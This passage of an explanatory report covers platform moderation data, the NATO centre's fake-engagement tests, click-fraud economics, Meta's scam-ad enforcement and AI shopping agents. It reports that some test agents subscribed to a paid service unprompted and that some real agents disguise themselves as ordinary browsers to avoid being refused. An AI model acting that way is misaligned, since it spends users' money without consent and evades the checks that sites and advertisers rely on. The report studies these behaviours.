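| Platform | Database entries per 100 monthly EU users | Own-initiative actions in the database | The same in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 200 | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 95 | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Facebook | 70 | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
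| Instagram | 18 | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | Under 1 | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 2.5 | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| X | 0.3 | None | 20.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.3 | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

Platforms differ even more in how they report automation. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because it acted on most of the posts the day they appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation. These differences reflect how companies fill in forms more than how they moderate, so the database can't be used to rank platforms by automation.

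The reported error rates also need caution. Platforms must report their automated systems' accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, and their *recall*, the share of rule-breaking items they find. Accuracy is nearly useless when few items break the rules. In the example above, a filter that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate with a 5% bot share. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% but recall of 52%, so its software found only about half of the rule-breaking items.

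YouTube reported recall of 99.96% for ads and 0.15% for users' content. Taken literally, the second figure means that its software finds 15 in every 10,000 rule-breaking items. If software made most of the 30 million removals in YouTube's report, that rate implies some 20 billion rule-breaking items in six months, so the figure probably reflects an error or an unusual definition.

The database also cannot show how much machine-made content platforms remove. It has a label for synthetic media, but TikTok never used it in those six months, while X put it on almost all of its 218,000 entries.

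Actions that platforms took on their own initiative make up over 99% of entries from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest, so users' reports account for very few removals there. On Pinterest, the median post acted on was 372 days old at the time of the decision, and by then it had probably earned whatever it was going to earn.

### What survives when researchers buy fake engagement

Independent tests avoid these reporting problems. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has bought fake engagement from commercial sellers since 2019 and counted how much of it the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round, which ran between September and November 2025. The researchers made 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts and spent €252. They received 37,814 likes,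 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from about 30,000 fake accounts.

| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | The same, 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| TikTok | 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
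| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% | 55% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok, one in a table and one in the text. Every platform they had tested before removed more than it had in 2024. About 76% of sellers' orders arrived within three days, down from 96% the year before, which the researchers take as a sign of better detection.

Platforms don't always remove a fake account's engagement when they close the account. VKontakte closed 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky closed 55% and left all of it. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported manually. TikTok removed fake activity from the posts they showed it but left similar activity on other posts.

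The team also automated the posting. ChatGPT wrote the text, an image service supplied a consistent character, and a scheduling tool published the posts on all the platforms without human involvement after setup. Half the posts in the main test were AI-made, and fake engagement reached them faster than it reached handmade posts on X and Instagram but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers suggest that the last three are better at spotting AI-made manipulation. With about 18 posts per platform, chance or the sellers' schedules could explain the difference just as well.

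The researchers spent €130 on ads for AI-made posts, using advertising accounts they had bought, and got 206,234 views. They then ordered fake comments on the ads. Instagram let through more than three times as many as they had paid for, X about a quarter, YouTube about a fifth, Facebook under 1% and TikTok none. In this scheme, the operator of the fake accounts is also the advertiser, so the platform earns money from it immediately.

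The test covers only cheap, bulk bots, and newer ones may be harder to find. Older bots mostly interact with each other, which creates a dense cluster that software can detect. Cyabra, a detection company that contributed to the study, finds that newer accounts use language models to write short, relevant comments under popular posts by real people. These accounts have fewer links to one another, and a reviewer who reads their comments one at a time has no reason to flag any of them.

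### Do language models prefer machine-written text?

If language models judge posts, it matters whether they go easier on text written by other models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested a related question by giving a model two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asking which product to buy. They did the same with abstracts of scientific papers. Human research assistants chose from the same pairs, without knowing who had written what, to check whether the machine text was simply better.

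*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that in the final version of the study, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. In the early version, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time, so quality may explain much of the models' preference for those abstracts. The human samples were small.

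The percentages may understate the true preference. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, and GPT-4 did so for products about 75% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, regardless of which text it preferred.

Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing. The advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. The models had similar preferences to one another. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the counts are public.

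A shared preference would help a mass poster, who would not need to know which model reviews the posts. Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and on this evidence such a switch wouldn't remove the preference. But all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product is a different task from checking a post against a rule. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give a reviewing model pairs of posts with the same content, one by a person and one by a machine, and compare how often it removes each.

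### When moderation completes the loop

Most slop breaks no content rule, so better content review makes little difference to it. Moderation then completes the loop by certifying these posts as safe to show beside ads, and cheaper review allows more of them to be certified.

Enforcement can break the loop if it removes enough fake engagement. When a platform pays 20 cents per thousand views, bought views stop being profitable once it detects about 40% of them. In the NATO centre's test, X removed 57% of the fake engagement and YouTube 44%, which would be enough, but Facebook removed only 21% and Instagram 16%. At $2 per thousand, the threshold is about 94%, and no platform came close. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted visible likes, comments, shares and views together, rather than the views that platforms paid for.

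How quickly a platform removes bought engagement matters as much as how much it removes. Most of it arrives within three days, so deleting it in the fourth week is too late to stop the likes from pushing a new post into more feeds.

Language models could help here if platforms used them to analyse behaviour. Meta's March announcement describes a system that recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, none of which would have alarmed a reviewer on its own. The same method could link hundreds of accounts whose individual likes look harmless. Once a platform has found these accounts, it can leave the post up but discount the likes and withhold the money, as Deezer does with fake plays.

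## Whether platforms and advertisers gain from stopping bots

A platform that refuses to pay a page for its fake audience may also have to stop billing advertisers for that audience. The cost to the platform depends on how advertisers respond to bots. Economists have studied this mostly through search ads, where each click has a price and the search engine decides which clicks to charge for.

In 2006 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said that advertisers would notice bad clicks and pay less for them, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Wilbur and Zhu tested that idea in *Click Fraud* with a model of an ad auction.

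### When advertisers know how many clicks are fake

Two shoe companies compete for one ad slot on a search page for a month. Let D be the extra profit that a company makes by holding the slot all month. The slot gets n clicks from real customers and r fake ones, and both companies know these numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid for every click. Each company bids the price at which winning would just break even:

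bid = D ÷ (n + r).

Suppose the real clicks are worth a total (D) of $100 to one company and $80 to the other, and there are 100 of them (n). With no fake clicks, the companies bid $1.00 and $0.80 per click, and the winner pays $0.80 for each of 100 clicks, or $80. If 25 fake clicks are added, a fifth of all clicks are fake, and both bids fall by a fifth, to $0.80 and $0.64. The winner now pays $0.64 for each of 125 clicks, so the search engine still receives $80 and the winner still gains $20.

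Schmidt was right about the advertisers in this example. But search engines also place ads on other companies' websites and pay the owners, and Wilbur and Zhu note that those payments can rise with fraud. Suppose 60 of the real clicks come from the search engine's own pages and 40 from honest partner sites, which keep 70% of the revenue from their clicks. A dishonest partner makes the 25 fake clicks.

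| | Without fake clicks | With 25 fake clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine keeps | $57.60 | $50.88 |
| Honest partner sites | $22.40 | $17.92 |
| Dishonest site | $0 | $11.20 |
| Total paid by the advertiser | $80.00 | $80.00 |

The dishonest site's $11.20 comes from the search engine and the honest sites, much as fake plays take money from other musicians. The search engine therefore has a reason to filter bots even if advertisers lower their bids by exactly enough to offset the fake clicks. If a competitor's bots had made the clicks on the search engine's own pages, it would lose nothing, because it pays nobody for those clicks.

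### When they have to guess

If neither company knows about the 25 fake clicks, they keep bidding $1.00 and $0.80. The winner pays $0.80 for each of 125 clicks, or $100, which is the full value of the slot to that company. The search engine earns $20 more than it would without fraud.

Wilbur and Zhu consider an intermediate case, in which companies know the odds of fake clicks but not how many they will get in a given month. Suppose each month has a three-in-four chance of no fake clicks and a one-in-four chance of 100, so the average is still 25. A company can protect itself by capping its budget, and the effect on the search engine depends on how similar the bidders are.

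If both companies value the slot at $80, the winner caps its budget at 100 clicks, because in a bad month each click would be worth only 40 cents to it. Its money then runs out halfway through a bad month, and the loser gets the slot for the rest of the month at a price that Wilbur and Zhu assume is zero. Losing the auction is now worth $10 on average, so both companies bid less. The price settles at 60 cents a click, and the search engine earns $60 a month.

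If one company values the slot at $200, a click is worth at least a dollar to it even in a bad month, so it sets no cap. Its competitor bids 70 cents, the weighted average of a click's value to it, which is 80 cents in normal months and 40 cents in bad ones. The first company wins and pays 70 cents a click, which comes to $70 in a normal month and $140 in a bad one.

| Fake clicks per month | Value of the slot to each company | Price per click | Search engine's average revenue |
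|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 and $80 | $0.80 | $80.00 |
| 25, and both companies know | $100 and $80 | $0.64 | $80.00 |
| 25, and neither company knows | $100 and $80 | $0.80 | $100.00 |
| 0 or 100, and both know the odds | $80 and $80 | $0.60 | $60.00 |
| 0 or 100, and both know the odds | $200 and $80 | $0.70 | $87.50 |

In Wilbur and Zhu's model, fraud hurts the search engine where bidders are alike, as they might be for a general phrase such as "running shoes", and helps it where one bidder gains far more than the rest, as a company does from searches for its own brand. The published version of their paper, *Click Fraud*, concludes that it can be in a search engine's interest to allow some fraud. A search engine that followed the model exactly would filter fraud more strictly in competitive auctions than in others, but Wilbur and Zhu have no evidence that any search engine does this.

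Budget caps also expose a company to competitors who click on its ads to use up its budget. If everyone knew the number of fake clicks, the winner would set its cap high enough to make the attack pointless. When the number is uncertain, a low cap limits the damage from dishonest websites but makes it easier for competitors to use up the budget, so the company can't fully guard against both.

Wilbur and Zhu also find that a known amount of fraud can raise revenue if the search engine ranks ads by bid multiplied by clicks, as Google did. This result looks weaker because they assume the winner pays the loser's unadjusted bid, whereas Google charges a winner only the minimum needed to keep its place. Under Google's rule, known fake clicks that hit both ads equally would again leave revenue unchanged.

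### Paying websites a share instead of a fee

A search engine can pay a partner site a fixed fee for each click or a share of the money that the click brings in. A fixed fee is the same however many clicks are fake. Under revenue sharing, each extra fake click lowers advertisers' bids, which also lowers what the site earns on its other clicks. In the model, one more fake click earns the site

share × price per click × (1 − the site's fraction of all clicks on the ad).

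The dishonest site in the example supplies 25 of the 125 clicks, or a fifth. It receives 70% of the 64-cent price of a click, or about 45 cents, but one more fake click raises its income by only about 36 cents.

The deterrent is much weaker for a small site. A site with 1% of an ad's clicks loses only 1% of the gain from cheating, and the rest of the damage falls on everyone else. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each site. A site would then supply all the clicks in its own auction, and the formula gives a gain of zero, because every fake click would lower the price by just enough to cancel its own payment. The same arithmetic applies to YouTube's pool for Shorts, where a typical creator has a tiny fraction of the views and bears almost none of the cost of faking more.

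### The case for filtering

Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, are more optimistic about search engines. In their model, a search engine has to reward publishers for generating clicks honestly. It could undercount invalid clicks and bill for them, but it would lose by doing so because of how others react. They conclude that better filtering helps search engines, publishers and advertisers, so search engines have an incentive to invest in it.

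The two papers are less opposed than they seem. Asdemir and colleagues study a network of outside publishers, where a fraudster takes money that the search engine and honest sites would otherwise keep. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, the search engine's gains from fraud come from advertisers who overpay but keep advertising. The model has only one search engine, so dissatisfied advertisers cannot switch to a competitor.

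*A Game of Clicks*, by Dritsoula and Musacchio, models two ad networks that compete for publishers by choosing how aggressively to filter clicks and what share of revenue to pay out. Advertisers pay more per click when a larger fraction of the billed clicks is real, so honest publishers earn more on a well-filtered network. Both networks end up filtering as aggressively as possible and compete only on the share they pay. The network with the worse filter has to offer a larger share.

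In Dritsoula and Musacchio's model, the network's best strategy is to filter so aggressively that it approaches rejecting every click, including real ones. This absurd result follows from the assumption that advertisers raise their bids to make up exactly for the clicks the network discards, so the network loses no revenue by discarding them. The model supports filtering only to the extent that advertisers can see the quality of what they buy. Dritsoula and Musacchio cite an earlier model by Mungamuru, Weis and Garcia-Molina, in which a network can also gain a market advantage by fighting fraud.

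Platforms and advertisers could also both check clicks. In *The Effect of Fraud Investigation Cost on Pay-Per-Click Advertising*, Chen, Jacob and colleagues describe a process in which the search engine rejects some clicks, the advertiser examines the rest, and a neutral investigator rules on any that they dispute. Better checking costs more, and neither party can see how carefully the other checks, so each is tempted to spend less on it.

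An earlier paper by the same group looked at disputes that the search engine investigates itself. When investigations are expensive, neither party improves its checking alone, even though both might be better off if both did. If a neutral party investigates instead, the search engine prefers the advertiser to pay when good detection is expensive for the search engine. Surprisingly, when detection is cheap, the search engine does better by paying for investigations itself. An advertiser who has to pay for disputes already has a reason to check carefully, so a lower price per click is enough to keep it doing so. Making the advertiser pay would therefore save the search engine money on investigations but lose it more on clicks.

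### Whether advertisers can tell

All these models depend on advertisers knowing at least roughly what they are buying. An advertiser doesn't need to count bots if it can judge its ads by sales, but sales are a very poor signal of how well ads work.

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments by large US retailers and financial firms that spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. The firms showed ads to a random group of people and could link each person to their purchases, which are far better conditions for measuring returns than most advertisers have.

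The typical retail campaign in the study cost 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it needed to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales averaged $7 per person over the period, but the standard deviation across people was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. With two million people, half of whom saw the ads, the firm would usually detect that a campaign this profitable had affected sales. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

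Only 10 of the study's 25 experiments were large enough to detect any effect, and only three could distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50%, according to a World Bank blog post. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that the range of plausible returns for the median campaign was more than 100 percentage points wide.

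Bots are even harder to detect this way. If a tenth of the ads went to bots, the gain per person would fall from 35 cents to 31.5 cents. Detecting that 3.5-cent drop takes a hundred times as many people as detecting the 35-cent gain, or about 200 million, so even a very large retailer would struggle to find a 10% bot share in its sales figures.

Advertisers who don't run experiments have even more trouble measuring whether their ads work. They often compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, but they aim their ads at likely buyers, who would have bought more anyway. When an ad costs half a cent and a sale brings $30 of profit, persuading one viewer in 6,000 is enough to break even, and almost any other difference between the two groups will hide an effect that small.

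Lewis and Rao also found that similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising. They argue that this is to be expected if firms get little feedback on what works. Their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A shoe company that sells only through its ads would notice if sales stopped, though probably not if they fell by 5%.

### What Uber found when it stopped paying

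Uber discovered its ad fraud problem more or less by accident. The Hustle's *Uber was swindled out of $100m in ad spend* reports that the company cut about $15 million of advertising in 2017 because the campaign group Sleeping Giants was pressing it over ads on the website Breitbart. New sign-ups didn't fall noticeably. In Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, Kevin Frisch, who ran Uber's performance marketing, says the company then turned off $100 million of its $150 million annual spending and "basically saw no change" in app installs.

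After Uber cut its ad spending, installs it had credited to ads showed up as people who had found the app themselves. indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless* puts the eventual cut at $120 million. Some ad networks had reported more clicks a day than they had active users.

Uber had already tied its payments to the event that is hardest to fake. It paid ad networks only when a real rider took a trip with a real credit card, Frisch says in Wytlabs' *How Uber's Advertising Team Combated Ad Fraud Amid Period of Protest*. Networks got around this by generating clicks on thousands of phones. When the owner of one of those phones later installed Uber on their own, the network claimed the credit and the fee.

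The story shows that much of the spending was useless, but not how much of it was fraudulent. Ads that real people ignored would have produced the same result, and as Tech.co's *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* points out, it can be impossible to tell fraud from a campaign that doesn't work. The figures are also an executive's recollection, and the cut wasn't a controlled experiment. Uber sued its agency, Fetch, in 2017, then dropped the case, and Fetch countersued over unpaid invoices.

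The case only partly fits the models. A large, data-rich company kept paying for advertising that was worth almost nothing, as in the $100 row of the auction table. But when it finally checked, it cut two-thirds of the spending instead of trimming its bids by a few per cent. Advertisers who can't measure fraud may tolerate it for years and then leave abruptly.

### Software that bids on what it can count

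Many advertisers now use automated bidding software that learns from the results platforms report. How the software responds to bots depends on the goal the advertiser sets.

Suppose the shoe company sets the software to get as many clicks as possible. One website sells clicks from real people for $1 each. Another sells clicks for 50 cents, but four in five come from bots. The software spends the company's money on the second site, where each human click really costs $2.50. Fake clicks attract spending in this case because the software counts them like real ones, whereas in the auction model they drive bids down.

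A shoe company that asks the software for sales instead is much safer, because bots rarely buy shoes. The software will bid less for the cheap site when it produces no sales, even if nobody knows why. This comes closest to the discounting that Schmidt described, and software can do it site by site, which Wilbur and Zhu thought too laborious for a person.

The software still fails if the sales data are wrong. It would rate networks like those Uber dealt with highly, because the data would show a click followed by a real customer. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* describes serious flaws in the usual ways of crediting sales to ads. Companies that sell through enquiries rather than online purchases are also exposed, because a bot can fill in a form and the software will then look for more visitors like that bot.

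### What Meta did about scam ads

The best evidence of how a platform weighs enforcement against revenue comes from scam ads. It doesn't bear directly on bots, because the advertisers are fraudsters and the victims are people. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a series that Reuters published in late 2025, based on internal Meta documents.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion clearly suspicious scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

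Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspects below that level more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". If the software's estimates were accurate, at least four in five of the advertisers it rated between 80% and 95% were fraudsters, and they could still buy ads. Some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Penalty bids cut the number of scam ads but earned Meta more on each one that remained. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that scam reports fell in tests and overall revenue fell slightly.

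Meta also limited how much revenue it would give up to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million, including losses from legitimate ads blocked by mistake. By comparison, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. But when Meta blocks a scam ad, the next bidder takes the slot, so Meta loses only the difference between the two bids. It could therefore remove far more than $135 million worth of scam ads before reaching the limit.

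Checking every advertiser's identity would have cost Meta about $2 billion and lost it up to 4.8% of its revenue, because some advertisers would fail the check or not take it. Staff thought they could do it in any country within six weeks, but the company chose to do so only where the law required it. Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it introduced other measures at the same time. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked ads more often in other countries.

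In China, a special team at Meta cut banned ads' share of revenue from 19% to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

Stone said that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that Meta had later found a lower figure, which he declined to give. He said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, and that the team in China was always temporary. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on the platform.

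That last point matters more for bots than for scams. Scammers pay Meta for ads and users bear most of the harm, whereas bots directly cost advertisers money. Meta therefore has more reason to stop bots than scam ads, and the 10% figure doesn't show how much fake traffic it tolerates. But a platform could decide how strictly to filter fake clicks the same way Meta handled scam ads. Meta knew roughly how much abuse there was, counted the revenue it would lose by acting, and set its thresholds with that in mind.

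### Lawsuits, fines and refunds

The documents also show that Meta compared the cost of enforcement with that of being caught. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than it earned from the ads, but the possible penalties have since grown. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to deal properly with scam ads. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide revenue, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the fine could exceed $12 billion, more than a year's income from the riskiest scam ads at the 2024 rate. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads in the past year.

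In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state wants the court to take back Meta's profits from the ads and appoint a monitor. Santa Clara County in California and the Consumer Federation of America had already sued. In one scam-ad case, Meta argues that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

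Advertisers billed for bot traffic have weaker remedies. Wilbur and Zhu report that search engines normally refund clicks when an advertiser presents evidence that they were fake. The refund includes no penalty, so a search engine that bills 64 cents for each fake click and refunds one in four still keeps 48 cents per click on average. Google paid $90 million in 2006 to settle a lawsuit over click fraud, a little over 1% of the roughly $7 billion that all search engines earned from ads that year. Losing a customer like Uber costs a platform much more than refunds do.

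Fake accounts also inflate the user counts that platforms report to investors. Suppose a platform has 100 million daily users, 5 million of them fake, and earns $1 billion a quarter. If it deletes the fakes and its revenue holds, its user count falls by 5%, while revenue per user rises from $10 to about $10.53. The drop will disappoint investors who watch user growth, but not those who watch revenue. A platform can avoid the drop by finding fewer fakes, though a buyer may then dispute its estimate of how many accounts are fake, as Elon Musk did with Twitter's.

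Audits could give advertisers the information about bot filtering that the models assume they already have. A search engine can't explain its filter to advertisers without revealing it to fraudsters, so Wilbur and Zhu proposed that a neutral body inspect the filters in confidence, much as Nielsen measures television audiences for both broadcasters and advertisers. The Media Rating Council now does part of this job, but its rules are loosest for the most elaborate bots, which advertisers are least able to detect on their own.

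## AI agents that shop and the ads they see

Advertisers who find bots in their audience bid less or leave, because most bots don't buy anything, but AI agents can shop for people. Someone who wants running shoes can ask an agent to search, compare and pay, so a shoe company that shows the agent an ad may get a sale. If enough people shopped this way, software could make up most of an ad's audience and advertisers would still have a reason to pay for the ad.

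### How much agents do on shopping sites

Traffic from AI agents grew about 80-fold (7,851%) from 2024 to 2025, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). Hardly anyone used agents in 2024, so the growth rate doesn't show how common they have become. In December 2025, agents produced 1.7% of the traffic that HUMAN traces to AI systems, compared with 74% from crawlers collecting training data and 24% from scrapers that fetch pages to answer users' questions.

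Growth in AI agent traffic has been uneven in 2026. In May the two leading agents were both web browsers with a built-in assistant, Perplexity's Comet with 47% of agent traffic and OpenAI's Atlas with 20.3%. PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* reports that traffic from Comet had fallen 6.8% since April and traffic from Atlas 9.2%. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that runs its own browser, fills in forms and can check out. Agent traffic in October was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level.

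Muse sent 59% of AI agent requests in October, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%, according to HUMAN data reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). Comet's share had fallen to 3.6%. Meta said that month that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. One product launch changed the market within two months, so past growth rates are a poor basis for a forecast.

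Most of this activity is research. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout page, a ratio of about 45 to 1. HUMAN counts requests, not completed orders, so its figures don't measure what share of shopping trips end in a purchase. Nearly every trip could reach the checkout if an agent typically opens 45 product and search pages per trip, but only about one in five could if it opens nine.

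Checkout requests roughly doubled in October, but total agent traffic grew faster, so the checkout share must have fallen from about 2.5% in September. New users may have tried out Muse by asking it to look things up before trusting it with a payment card.

### What agents respond to

Showing an ad to an AI agent is worth paying for only if the ad can change what the agent buys. Stöckl and Nitu (2025) studied this with hotel bookings in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*. The agents did not ignore ads or systematically avoid them. They gave more weight to keywords and structured data, such as price, availability and specifications, than to the pictures and emotional appeals that sway people.

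A follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), put agents on a copy of a news website filled with banners, animations, videos, cookie notices and paywalls. Three used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and worked mainly from the page's code. The fourth, OpenAI's Operator, worked from images of the screen. In 300 initial trials on ten tasks, the agents never scrolled more than two screens down, and they clicked on a banner only when it had a text button or label that software could read. Such agents would probably not click on a photograph of a shoe with the price drawn into the image, but they might click on the same offer written as text.

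In one of the tests, users could enter a prize draw only by buying a subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70%. Ads can therefore get an agent to spend its user's money on something the user may not want.

Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure separately how each feature of a listing affects an AI agent's choices. Their software randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and reviews, and whether it had a "sponsored" label or the shop's endorsement. Suppose an agent picks a pair of shoes in 12 of 100 trials without the sponsored label and in nine of 100 with it. Because the software assigned the label at random, the label probably caused the drop, provided there were enough trials to rule out luck.

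All the models tested favoured products in the top row, but they differed on which column they favoured. Endorsements made a product more likely to be chosen, and sponsored labels made it less likely. A paid slot near the top of the page would therefore help the shoe company through its position and hurt it through its label, and the net effect could differ between models. Like people, the agents preferred lower prices and higher ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models.

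When a seller in the mock shop used an AI agent to make small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents, the product gained a substantial share of sales. This fits the earlier finding that language models favour machine-written product descriptions far more than people do. A company that expects some of its customers to be AI agents has a reason to let software write its ads, even if people like the result less.

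These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the agents now visiting shops run on newer ones. An advertiser who learned how to appeal to one model might have to start again after the next update. The test agents also had no real customers to complain about bad purchases.

### How an agent's ad view is counted and billed

Verification firms mostly treat agents as bots. According to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), HUMAN classes agents as general invalid traffic if they declare themselves and as sophisticated invalid traffic if they hide what they are. HUMAN sees tens of millions of ad-auction requests linked to AI systems each week and filters them all out. It considers agents a minor source of abuse compared with established kinds of fraud.

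Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify also counted agents as general invalid traffic in late 2025, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*. An IAS spokesperson said this protected advertisers from paying for views by software. But it can hurt publishers whose articles agents read. One mid-sized advertiser stopped all its spending on the news site Salon after IAS reported a spike in invalid traffic, which Salon's Justin Wohl attributed to agents. Wohl complained that plenty of the site's readers were still human. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells ads for publishers, had looked into the problem and found too little agent traffic to worry about.

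DoubleVerify has since moved towards counting some agents as an audience. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* describes a service that separates agents acting for real customers from other bots. Gilit Saporta, who runs DoubleVerify's fraud lab, gave the example of asking Comet to find her son a peach-scented hair product. The agent may take in ads that Saporta never sees, and DoubleVerify could count those as valid impressions. The agent may also click in the wrong place when it has trouble with a shop's checkout, which inflates the click count.

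The Media Rating Council hasn't decided whether ad views by AI shopping agents should count. In November it moved back the timetable for its new AI standards. Rijo (2026), in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*, reports that the first draft is now due for public comment in the first quarter of 2027, and a second by the middle of the year. The drafts will also cover ads inside chatbots' answers.

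Google's published definitions of invalid traffic and clicks don't mention AI agents acting for customers. *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) defines invalid traffic as ad activity that doesn't come from a real person with genuine interest, which leaves it unclear whether activity by an agent acting for such a person is invalid. Google's *Invalid clicks* is stricter and lists clicks from automated tools and bots among those that advertisers don't pay for.

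Under Google's rule, the shoe company could get a sale without paying for the click. If Google identifies a click as invalid after it has led to a purchase, it removes the click from the advertiser's reports and credits the charge where it can, but leaves the purchase in place. As a result, reports occasionally show more sales than clicks. This is rare today, but if agents began to make a large share of purchases, Google would be giving away some of its most valuable clicks and would have a strong reason to change its definition of an invalid click.

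### Telling a customer's agent from a fraud bot

All these rules depend on recognising agents, which is becoming harder. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 included no verified identity. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports that more than 65% of Arkose's customers had encountered agents at logins, registrations or checkouts.

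Some fraudsters now pose as AI agents because many sites let well-known AI companies' software through. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 414,210 visits to one online marketplace in which attackers impersonated an AI agent while trying out stolen passwords. It also describes a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A filter that relied on these claimed identities would have let in the attackers as agents and counted the real agent as a person.

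HUMAN Security points out that software that races through product pages and completes a checkout could be someone's shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and its behaviour doesn't show which. The company also found that some people use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to fake interest in websites. These agents visited sites using made-up tracking tags, so that the visits seemed to come from social media posts.

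Legitimate agents also have reasons not to identify themselves. United Airlines has rewritten its contract to bar AI agents from buying tickets, according to *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026). An agent that identified itself would make it easy for the airline to refuse the booking. Publishers gain little when agents identify themselves, because verification firms exclude those agents' ad views from the count. Advertisers benefit most from disclosure, because they then don't have to pay for the agents' clicks, but they don't control the agents.

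### One sale, from the ad to the card payment

Suppose Google's Performance Max writes a search ad for the shoe company's $90 running shoes. A runner asks an agent for a pair under $100 that fits wide feet. The agent searches and opens several product pages, including the company's, which it reaches by clicking the ad. The click costs the company $1. The product description matches the request except that it doesn't mention width.

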